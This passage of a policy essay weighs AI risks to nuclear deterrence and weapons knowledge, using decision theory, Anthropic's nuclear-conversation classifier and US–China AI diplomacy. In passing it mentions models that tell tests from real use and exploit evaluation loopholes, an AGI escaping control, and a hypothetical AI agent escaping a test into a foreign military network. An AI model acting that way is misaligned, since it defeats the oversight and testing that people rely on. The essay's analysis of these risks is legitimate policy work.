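Records of real misuse are another source of evidence. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so people evidently do try to use AI this way. But the company publishes only selected cases, and a case it stopped does not show how much the model would have helped.

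### Nuclear knowledge and classification

There is much less public evidence about nuclear weapons. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons section of Anthropic's 2025 system card focused on biological threats. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main thresholds for weapons knowledge, described above, are about biology and chemistry.

One reason is that a company can't easily test for nuclear knowledge by itself. Grading a model's answers about bomb design requires knowing the right answers, and many of those are secret. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the sensitivity of the information makes the risk hard to evaluate for "a private company acting alone". American law also restricts this information more than ordinary secrets, because it can treat information about weapon design as classified even when a private person has worked it out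 independently.

Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. By August 2025 the two had worked together for more than a year on how to use Claude safely in top-secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Government specialists have also red-teamed Claude for nuclear risks.

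They can't publish the results the way Hong and colleagues did. An official who said that one of the model's answers was correct would be confirming a secret. Saying that an answer was wrong could also help a weapon maker by ruling out a possibility. A foreign government might learn even from an overall score whether the model was worth questioning further. The Nth Country Experiment, in effect an early test of how much published information could help a bomb designer, had the same problem. The public could read its records only after the government declassified them.

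Anthropic and the NNSA did publish an account of a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. It is meant to let a student ask about reactors while catching someone who wants help with a weapon. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, and that the developers tested the classifier on more than 300 prompts, which were artificial to protect users' privacy. It sorted them with 96 per cent accuracy. Anthropic has since used it on real conversations and says that early data suggest it works well.

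That accuracy is less impressive when real threats are rare. Suppose ten out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects are concerning. If the classifier misjudges 4 per cent of both concerning and innocent conversations, it will catch nine or ten of the concerning ones but also flag about 4,000 innocent ones. Anthropic can reduce the false alarms by setting the classifier to flag less, but it will then miss more concerning conversations. Artificial prompts may also be easier to classify than questions from someone trying to hide their purpose.

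The classifier also doesn't measure uplift. It can flag a concerning conversation, but it can't show whether Claude's answers would have brought anyone closer to a bomb than a library would. NNSA officials may have a good idea of how much Claude would help, but the public does not.

This gap matters less for small groups than it would in biology, because they would still lack plutonium or highly enriched uranium. It matters most for states that already have the material.

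## How to weigh a risk that cannot be verified

OpenAI and Anthropic put extra safeguards on some of their models without knowing whether those models would help anyone make a weapon. Governments face similar uncertainty when they order submarines that will have to stay hidden for decades. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules for such cases. These rules often lead to different choices, and one that is sensible for weapons knowledge can be dangerous when applied to a disarming strike.

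### Expected value

The standard rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total, or expected value. By this rule, a precaution is worth paying for if

r × p × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of the probability that the precaution removes, and C is what the precaution costs.

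The rule suits an insurer, which makes thousands of similar decisions and can take p from its records. Nobody has such records for a disarming strike. Suppose a strike would kill 100 million people and a government will pay $10 million to prevent one death, so that L is $1,000 trillion. A precaution that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth buying if p is above 1 in 10,000. The precaution is worth $100 billion if p is 1 in 1,000, but only $1 billion if p is 1 in 100,000. The government cannot determine from the available evidence which of those two probabilities is nearer the truth, so its decision depends almost entirely on whose estimate it uses.

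A second difficulty is that L can be so large that it outweighs even an absurdly small p. In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who tries to persuade the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. The mugger claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep this promise, so the expected return is 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands it over. If Pascal had thought the chance was a thousand times smaller, the mugger could have made up for it by promising a thousand times as many days.

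One reply to Pascal's mugging, made by Baumann (2009) in *Counting on numbers*, is that bigger promises are less likely to be kept. This reply works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. That seems reasonable for a stranger in an alley, but there is no general reason why a disaster a thousand times worse should be a thousand times less likely.

Another reply, to ignore any probability below some cut-off, can miss small risks that add up. If a disaster could happen in 10,000 different ways, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the total risk is about 1 per cent, and someone who ignored each of them would ignore all of it. It might be better to limit how much any outcome can be worth, since Bostrom's Pascal gets into trouble partly because he accepts no such limit. In Russell's sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for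 his own mistakes in calculating expected values, and they discuss how far that would protect him.

The problem can arise without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub argues that Pascal should buy him a pint because an everyday action has a tiny chance of affecting the whole future of humanity.

Most fears about AI and weapons differ from the mugger's threat. Their probabilities are unknown but not astronomically small, and the losses would be in the millions or hundreds of millions of lives. People can still easily fall into the mugger's way of arguing, for example by answering every doubt about the probability of a disarming strike with a worse catastrophe, such as one state ruling the world for ever.

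### Ranges instead of single numbers

A government with no good reason to choose 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100,000 could use the whole range. The table applies that range to three precautions, each of which removes a tenth of the risk in the example above.

| Cost of the precaution | Worth buying if the probability is above | Verdict for the range |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1 in 200,000 | Buy it |
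| $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | Open |
| $200 billion | 1 in 500 | Don't buy it |

In the first and last rows, every probability in the range gives the same answer, so the government can decide without settling on one. This is an advantage over expected value, which would have required officials to agree on p even where it made no difference. In the middle row, the answer depends on which probability in the range is used, so the government needs a further rule.

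Stewart (2025) lists several cautious decision rules in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. Gamma-maximin judges each option by its expected value at the least favourable probability in the range, here 1 in 1,000. At that probability, doing nothing has an expected loss of $1,000 billion, while buying the $10 billion precaution has an expected total cost of $910 billion, so the rule favours buying. The Hurwicz criterion takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. In the best case, 1 in 100,000, doing nothing costs $10 billion on average and buying costs $19 billion. A government using this criterion would therefore buy the precaution if it gave the worst case more than about 9 per cent of the weight.

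*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for leaning towards the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, which means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable because nobody can say precisely what they are. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving bad outcomes extra weight because they are bad. The distinction matters when new evidence arrives. If a study narrowed the range to something close to 1 in 50,000, a government averse only to ambiguity would have little reason left to buy the $10 billion precaution, but one that was very averse to risk might still want it.

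Choosing the ends of a probability range can be as arbitrary as choosing a single number. For many questions in this field, a range from zero to 100 per cent accurately reflects how little is known, but it settles almost no decisions.

Another method is to give each probability in the range its own weight and take the average. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, does this for the danger of an AGI escaping human control and gets an average risk of about 1.6 per cent, but argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. This is only partly right. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The average is about 0.5 per cent, and someone who must decide today and wants the best expected result should use it. But the true figure is either fifty times lower or twice as high, which is a good reason to pay for research before doing anything expensive.

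### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Any calculated probability comes from an argument, and arguments can have flaws. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. If X is the disaster and A means that the analysis is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The upright bar means "given". Analysts can estimate only P(X | A), the risk if their own reasoning is right.

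Suppose a navy's analysts put the chance that its missile submarines become vulnerable within 20 years at 0.1 per cent. Their superiors think there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the risk is 5 per cent. The overall risk is then (0.1% × 0.9) + (5% × 0.1), or 0.59 per cent. This is nearly six times the analysts' figure, and about 85 per cent of it comes from the possible flaw. If more work by the analysts reduced their estimate to one in a million, the total would still be about 0.5 per cent, so the navy would do better to have somebody else check the reasoning.

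Ord and his co-authors distinguish flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. The theory of how light and sound travel is very unlikely to be wrong, but a model of submarine detection could easily leave out a way of finding them.

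Serious errors are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Cokol, Iossifov and others, which used a statistical model to estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. A 20-year forecast about military technology is surely less reliable than a typical paper in medicine, so a 10 per cent chance of serious error does not seem too high.

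The main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. An influential study put one such risk, from an American collider, below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere. A physicist at an Oxford conference spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support such a number.

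A flaw in a reassuring argument does not always mean there is a danger. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if they hadn't, nobody would be here to notice. The corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year.

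Independent arguments for safety are less likely to all be wrong than a single argument is. If the navy had two independent reasons for thinking its submarines safe, each with a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be only 1 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, the overall risk would fall from 0.59 to about 0.15 per cent. Submarines have roughly this kind of protection, because signals fade in water and an attacker that overcame this would still have to sink every boat at nearly the same moment. The two reasons are not fully independent, though, because an AI that transformed submarine detection might also be good at coordinating the attack.

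The formula applies equally to confident predictions of disaster. The Australian study of "transparent oceans" put the chance that submarines become detectable by the 2050s at 80 per cent. A reader who thinks the study's method has a 40 per cent chance of being unsound, and who would otherwise put the chance of detection at 20 per cent, should put it at 56 per cent. A forecaster who is 99 per cent sure of disaster has the same problem as the physicist who gave a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, because few arguments about future technology have a 99 per cent chance of being sound.

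The method's weak point is P(X | not A), the risk if the analysis is wrong, because there is usually no evidence from which to estimate it. In the navy's case, lowering it from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent gives an overall risk of 0.14 per cent, and raising it to 50 per cent gives about 5.1 per cent. An alarmist can therefore get almost any answer by imagining what the analysts might have missed.

Ord and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that their method might forbid people to drop a pencil because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. That also seems the best answer to Pascal's mugger, who gives no reason to think that handing over the wallet is more likely to be rewarded than keeping it. It is worth insisting on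 a plausible mechanism before putting a number on the risk of a disaster, because the mechanism gives a reason to think one choice is riskier than the other.

### Precautionary principles

Precautionary principles guide decisions when there are no trustworthy probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two famous versions. One, from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version is weak because it rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't require anyone to act.

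The 1998 Wingspread statement, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is stronger. Under it, people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and an activity's proponents must bear the burden of proof. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes an even stronger formula, under which people should phase out or greatly restrict any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Taken literally, that would end much AI research, since a mechanism can be plausible but unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

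The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, because precautions carry risks of their own. A government that fears an attack on its missile silos might adopt launch on warning, which makes it more likely to start a war over a false alarm. If it stopped its own AI research instead, it would lose the medical benefits and might let a less careful rival take the lead. A strong version would forbid both choices, as well as doing nothing. Sunstein thinks weak versions avoid this problem only because they are trivial.

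Defenders of precaution reply that the principle applies only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Asbestos supports their point, since restricting it too early would have cost money, while restricting it too late led to deaths. The philosopher McKinnon makes a similar comparison for climate change. She calls the result "Unnecessary Expenditure" if the world takes precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, and "Methane Nightmare" if it takes none and the worst happens. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that the weak versions of the principle do have some force, because they rule out any decision method that leads to inaction merely because the numbers are missing.

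These replies work well for pollution but less well for nuclear deterrence, where a needless precaution can lead to the war it was meant to prevent. Arnoldussen writes in the *Erasmus Law Review* that people use precautionary reasoning to defend far-reaching measures against security threats as well as environmental ones. A state could even use it to justify bombing a rival's data centre because the AI inside might one day find the state's submarines.

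### Gardiner's conditions for assuming the worst

Philosophers often turn the precautionary principle into maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. As a general rule, it is far too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first option to avoid the 5, even if the 15 is 99 per cent likely.

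Stephen Gardiner (2004) therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. A version he published in 2006 has a fourth:

1. The people deciding don't know the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt them.
2. They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
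4. The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner thinks climate change qualifies. For the second condition, he cites an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 per cent of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling calculated that, with a loss of that size, income per person in the United States would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

The fourth condition keeps out fanciful dangers. Hopster notes that other philosophers have similar requirements, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". The condition brings back the problem of deciding what counts as realistic, but that is easier to argue about than a probability because people can examine a mechanism step by step. *There is no core to precaution* doubts that any single formula can capture what careful people do, and instead describes several precautionary practices in navigation.

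Two rules that both look cautious can conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dying lake that a chemical might save. Losing the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink from it counts as −5. Maximin compares the worst result of each option. That is −17 for adding the chemical, because the lake may die anyway, and −12 for doing nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret compares how much worse off each option could leave people than the correct choice would have. Doing nothing could leave them worse off by 7, if the chemical would have worked, and adding it could leave them worse off by 5, if the lake dies anyway, so minimax regret favours adding it. A supporter and an opponent of launch on warning could both call their positions cautious in the same way.

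The table applies Gardiner's conditions to the two fears about AI. The third row also covers whether the worst case under the cautious option is bearable, because maximin makes little sense if it isn't.

| Condition | Disarming strike | Weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the probabilities | True | True, though researchers can measure parts of the risk |
| Caution gives up little | True of hiding weapons better, false of stopping AI research | True of refusing detailed help with dangerous pathogens, false of restricting biology in general |
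| Only the incautious option has an unacceptable worst case | Often false, because a precaution can lead to war | Usually true, because the main cost is slower research |
| The danger is realistic | More so for mobile launchers than for submarines in the open ocean | More so for trained people working on pathogens than for a small group that wants a nuclear bomb |

Weapons knowledge comes closer to meeting all four. A company that refuses to help with dangerous pathogens will annoy some legitimate scientists and may delay useful work. This harm would be much more serious if the refusals held up a vaccine during an epidemic. But in most circumstances it is small compared with a deliberate epidemic, so maximin supports the refusal.

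For a disarming strike, what maximin recommends depends on the precaution and on which state takes it. If the United States declined to launch on warning, in the worst case it would lose its silos but could still retaliate from submarines. The worst case of launching on warning is a nuclear war over a false alarm, so under maximin the United States should wait. The choice is harder for a state that keeps nearly all its weapons on land, because waiting could cost it the whole arsenal. To apply maximin, that state must first judge whether losing its arsenal is worse than starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, and maximin includes no method for judging that.

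Another difference is that a rival state responds to precautions. If China adds warheads because it fears American AI, the United States may become more afraid and more dangerous. Terrorists do not build more weapons in response when an AI company tightens its safeguards. A rule that treats the danger as fixed is therefore safer to use for weapons knowledge than for deterrence.

### The dispute over AI probabilities

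The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use probability estimates about AI, at least for the risk that it drives humanity extinct. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

Forecasters can estimate a risk by induction from similar past events, as an insurer does when it prices a policy from other drivers' accidents, but no past event resembles human extinction by AI. They can also deduce the risk from a reliable theory. This partly works for asteroids, because astronomers understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technology and politics. The remaining method is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings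 dressed up as numbers".

A forecasting tournament held in late 2022 shows how widely estimates of an unverifiable risk can vary. AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median for superforecasters was 0.38 per cent, and three quarters of them put the risk at about 1 per cent or less. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

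Track records cannot show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that she is worse than a perfect forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. Someone who exaggerates rare dangers a thousandfold could therefore have an excellent record.

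Their last argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do has to be able to explain why, and it cannot do that with an estimate that has no method behind it. They also think such estimates lead to a version of Pascal's wager, in which extinction is so bad that even a poorly supported 1 per cent chance of it justifies drastic measures. They would reject restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one.

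One of Narayanan and Kapoor's critics, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well. This is persuasive for predictions that events will soon test, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for much the same reason. For example, the forecasters who expected AI to double novices' success in the laboratory trial were badly wrong, and everyone could see by how much. But the argument doesn't help with extinction or a disarming strike, because no forecaster will build up a record of predicting them.

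A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a better objection. If the risk is so uncertain, how can they be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to make the risk worse? And if good policies should still help when the risk is negligible, shouldn't they also help when it is high?

Officials also cannot easily avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. A government that turns down the $10 billion precaution in the earlier example is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 10,000, even if no official has written that down. Working backwards from the decision is probably the best use of numbers here, because it makes officials state what they would have to believe without pretending that anyone has measured the risk.

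Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who would restrict AI, while the Wingspread statement puts it on those who want to go ahead. Neither seems right for every case. We can reasonably demand a great deal of evidence before banning a whole field of research, and much less before a company refuses to help troubleshoot work on a dangerous virus.

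Their argument is also weaker against fears about weapons than against fears of extinction. Physics determines how far away a magnetometer can detect a submarine, just as it determines the path of an asteroid. Trials with volunteers and the history of weapons programmes give some basis for induction about biological weapons. Researchers can therefore put defensible numbers on some of the steps that would lead to a disaster, but they cannot defend a single probability for the whole sequence. A politician who hears "a 3 per cent chance of a disarming strike" should ask which steps anyone has measured.

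### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on which both Narayanan and Kapoor worked, describes the choice facing governments as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may get stuck with measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks.

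A government can roughly estimate the value of waiting for more evidence. Suppose it can take a $10 billion precaution now or wait a year for a study that will settle whether a danger is real, and it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is. Waiting has an 80 per cent chance of saving the $10 billion, so the expected saving is $8 billion. But if the danger is real, the disaster could happen during that year. Suppose the disaster would cost $1,000 trillion and the precaution would prevent it. If a real danger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the disaster that year, waiting has an expected cost of $20 billion, and the government should act now. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is only $2 billion, and waiting is the better choice.

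The dilemma is much less severe for precautions that the government can undo. If a precaution costs $1 billion a year and the government can drop it when the study comes out, waiting for the study saves only the first year's $1 billion. Starting at once is then worthwhile even if the chance of disaster during that year is 1 in 100,000.

In the example, the study settles the question, but no study will settle whether a disarming strike would work. A government that waits for proof has therefore in effect decided not to act. Tests of AI models may also become less informative over time. According to the report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

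### Five questions to ask

These rules suggest five questions that a government or company can ask about a danger and a particular response to it. It needs to consider the two together because responses to the same fear can carry very different risks, as launch on warning and quieter submarines do.

1. Is there a mechanism whose steps people can name and partly check? If not, the danger may justify research but not costly action.
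2. How severe would the harm be, and would it be severe even on a moderate estimate? An argument that works only for the largest imaginable loss has the same fault as the mugger's.
3. Can people recover from the harm, and can they undo the response if the fear turns out to be wrong?
4. What does the response cost, including any new danger it creates? The cost implies a break-even probability, and whoever supports the response should be willing to defend a figure above it.
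5. Would waiting produce evidence that could change the decision, and how much could go wrong in the meantime?

The fear that AI will discover an unknown way to find submarines fails at the first question. It justifies paying physicists to look for such a method, but not giving up submarines.

Launch on warning does better on the first two questions, because the mechanism for an attack on silos is clear and the harm would be immense. It does badly on the third and fourth, because it adds a risk of accidental war and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Better evidence about a rival's AI would not remove either problem.

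Withholding detailed help with dangerous pathogens does much better. Such help could plausibly lead to an epidemic, particularly if it reached people who already have laboratory training, and an epidemic could kill millions. The restriction prevents some useful research, but a company can lift it later, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies other people have. Waiting also helps because a larger trial with trained participants and current models would give much better evidence than exists today, and the company can keep the restriction in place while somebody runs it.

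## Precautions that make sense under uncertainty

Nobody is likely to prove soon whether AI could disarm a nuclear power or guide a small group through making a weapon. Governments and companies still have to choose precautions, and some have little downside if the fear is wrong, while others could start a war. They can sort most of these precautions by asking three questions, which summarize the decision rules in the previous section: whether the measure would help even if the feared capability never arrived, whether they could undo it, and whether it might provoke the harm they want to prevent.

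| Measure | Helps even if the capability never arrives? | Can people undo it? | Could it provoke harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI to find flaws in one's own command network | Yes, since ordinary hackers could use the same flaws | Yes | Hardly |
| Making missile submarines harder to follow | Yes | Slowly | Little, unless they patrol near a rival's coast |
| Keeping a person in charge of any launch | Yes, it also guards against false alarms | Yes, even in secret | No |
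| An emergency line between governments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leaving a rival's missile submarines alone | Yes, in a crisis | Within days | Hardly |
| Safeguards on AI models | Somewhat | Yes | No |
| Checking orders for made-to-order DNA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automatic retaliation | No, it adds a risk of accidents | Not after a launch | Yes |
| Attacking a rival's AI laboratories | No | No | Yes |

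### Protecting the ability to retaliate

Generous and colleagues want the American nuclear laboratories to use AI on a large scale to look for new threats to the United States. They argue that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover, so the only way to know is to try.

That is a good argument for searching one's own command network, but the search has to be very thorough. Suppose a network has 20 serious flaws and a rival has an even chance of finding each one. If the owner finds and fixes half of them, and the two searches are independent, the rival will almost certainly still have a flaw to use. The rival's chance of having one falls to 64 per cent if the owner fixes 90 per cent of the flaws, and to about 10 per cent if the owner fixes 99 per cent. The owner might do better, because two sides using similar AI would tend to find the same flaws. A state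 should still keep backup routes that run on different software.

The same programme could look for flaws in a rival's network. Generous and colleagues also expect states to search for better offensive designs. That kind of search is much more provocative. Even a defensive review produces a list of flaws that spies would want to steal, so the reviewers need to fix them quickly and keep few copies of the list.

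The useful measures for submarines are mostly old ones, such as quieter machinery, decoys and patrols around the home port. The port matters most for Britain. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking any given boat, sending a second one to sea raises the chance that at least one survives from 5 per cent to only about 10 per cent. If better protection on the way out of port cut the attacker's chance to 50 per cent, even a single boat would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving.

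A state could also agree not to follow its rival's missile submarines, or to keep its attack submarines out of agreed waters. This would calm a crisis whether or not AI improves detection. The main objection is that nobody could verify compliance, because a navy can't prove it isn't following someone. The United States would also give up a way to limit damage in a war, and its attack submarines have other reasons to be in some of those waters. A binding treaty therefore seems unlikely. A state could more realistically avoid building sensor networks whose only plausible use is to watch a rival's patrol areas, since the rival can see at least some of the construction.

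Having nuclear and AI specialists work together would be an inexpensive way to improve judgements about these risks. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI experts understand the technology best but don't know nuclear deterrence, while nuclear experts aren't necessarily following the latest AI. For example, a submariner could tell an engineer which recordings of enemy submarines are likely to exist, and the engineer could then judge whether they are enough to train a model.

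The other precaution is restraint in claims about decisive AI weapons. RAND's workshops concluded that a system for tracking launchers can be destabilising if it merely looks capable, so an official or executive who promises such a system may cause some of that instability without building it. Restraint still allows honest warnings, which should name the mechanism and admit how much of it is untested.

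### Who decides to launch

In July 2026 a conference of about 200 people, including Nobel prizewinners, AI specialists, senior Catholic clergy and former national leaders, adopted the Rome Declaration, according to Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026). The declaration warns that AI in nuclear systems "leaves little time for, or even replaces, human judgement in a crisis". Valledaostaglocal.it's *Roma firma la pace del futuro* (2026) reports that its signatories want a treaty against the irresponsible use of AI in nuclear command and launch systems that would keep people in effective control at all times. They also want measures to stop people from using AI to attack nuclear infrastructure.

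They also reject security based on permanent deterrence, a position no nuclear-armed government is likely to accept. But a government that doesn't accept the rest can still promise never to automate the launch decision.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and spoke at the Rome meeting, calls human control necessary but insufficient in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Kimball points out that governments have not agreed on what human control means and have no way to hold one another to it. A president with four minutes to choose from a list that software drew up still counts as "in the loop". People under stress also tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

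So it matters a great deal what the person sees, how long they have, and whether they can realistically say no. An official who sees the raw sensor readings next to the AI's conclusion has some chance of noticing a mistake. Kimball also wants states to stop relying on prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time but would be riskier for states that keep nearly all their weapons on land.

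He also proposes automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A firebreak that trips by mistake would not launch missiles, as a faulty automatic retaliation system could. But an enemy might trip one deliberately to prevent retaliation, so states would probably accept firebreaks more readily in the software that analyses warnings and suggests responses than in the links that carry a launch order.

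Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Without such reporting and audits, outsiders have almost no way to check a promise of human control. A foreign auditor would learn too much about the command network, so a state is more likely to admit its own auditors, whose findings would reassure its legislature more than its rivals.

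### The US–China channel

Chinese and American leaders have discussed an emergency line for AI since they met at Woodside, California, in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap".

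In November 2024 the two sides nevertheless reached an understanding in Peru. The wording the White House published affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves room for AI in warning and planning. That is narrower than the agreement the newspaper describes, which would keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

The Trump administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In September they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese government uses "AI".

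Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other, and probably hire technical staff to handle them. He thinks a likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent that gets into another country's systems without permission. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that word of any incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

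The talks have since produced few details. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither the channel's staff nor the response to an alert had been made public.

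Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer and says Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. By late November neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was running.

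The channel is still worth having. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and turned up in a Chinese military network, Chinese officers might take it for the start of an attack. A prompt explanation could stop them from responding, but a government that was attacking would also call it an accident. The explanation would be much more believable if it included something the Chinese could check, such as technical details for finding the agent and shutting it out. Companies and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to share those details, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

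### Arms control after New START

Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, but Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n-policy at summit* (2026). In May 2026 Xi and Putin criticised Washington for letting the treaty lapse and said Golden Dome threatened strategic stability.

The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), issued in Shenzhen in November, doesn't mention AI. Its best-known sentence, that a nuclear war cannot be won, also appears in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Russia joined that statement less than two months before it invaded Ukraine, so the sentence on its own is weak evidence of restraint.

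Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed a new crisis-communication mechanism among all three powers. This has better prospects than a three-way treaty, because China still wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts any limits. It would also be the first such mechanism to cover the powers most likely to misread one another's AI programmes. Kimball told the Associated Press that "we need more than diplomatic theater" and that the summit could at best begin a process.

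The diplomats will also have to agree on what "strategic stability" means. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, finds that Washington uses the term to mean keeping competition manageable, while Beijing also includes respect for its "core interests".

Without waiting for a treaty, Russia and the United States could resume exchanging the warhead and missile numbers they used to declare under New START. Either could stop at any time. Each side would have to guess less about the other's arsenal, though the numbers would not show what AI can do.

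### Automatic retaliation and preventive attack

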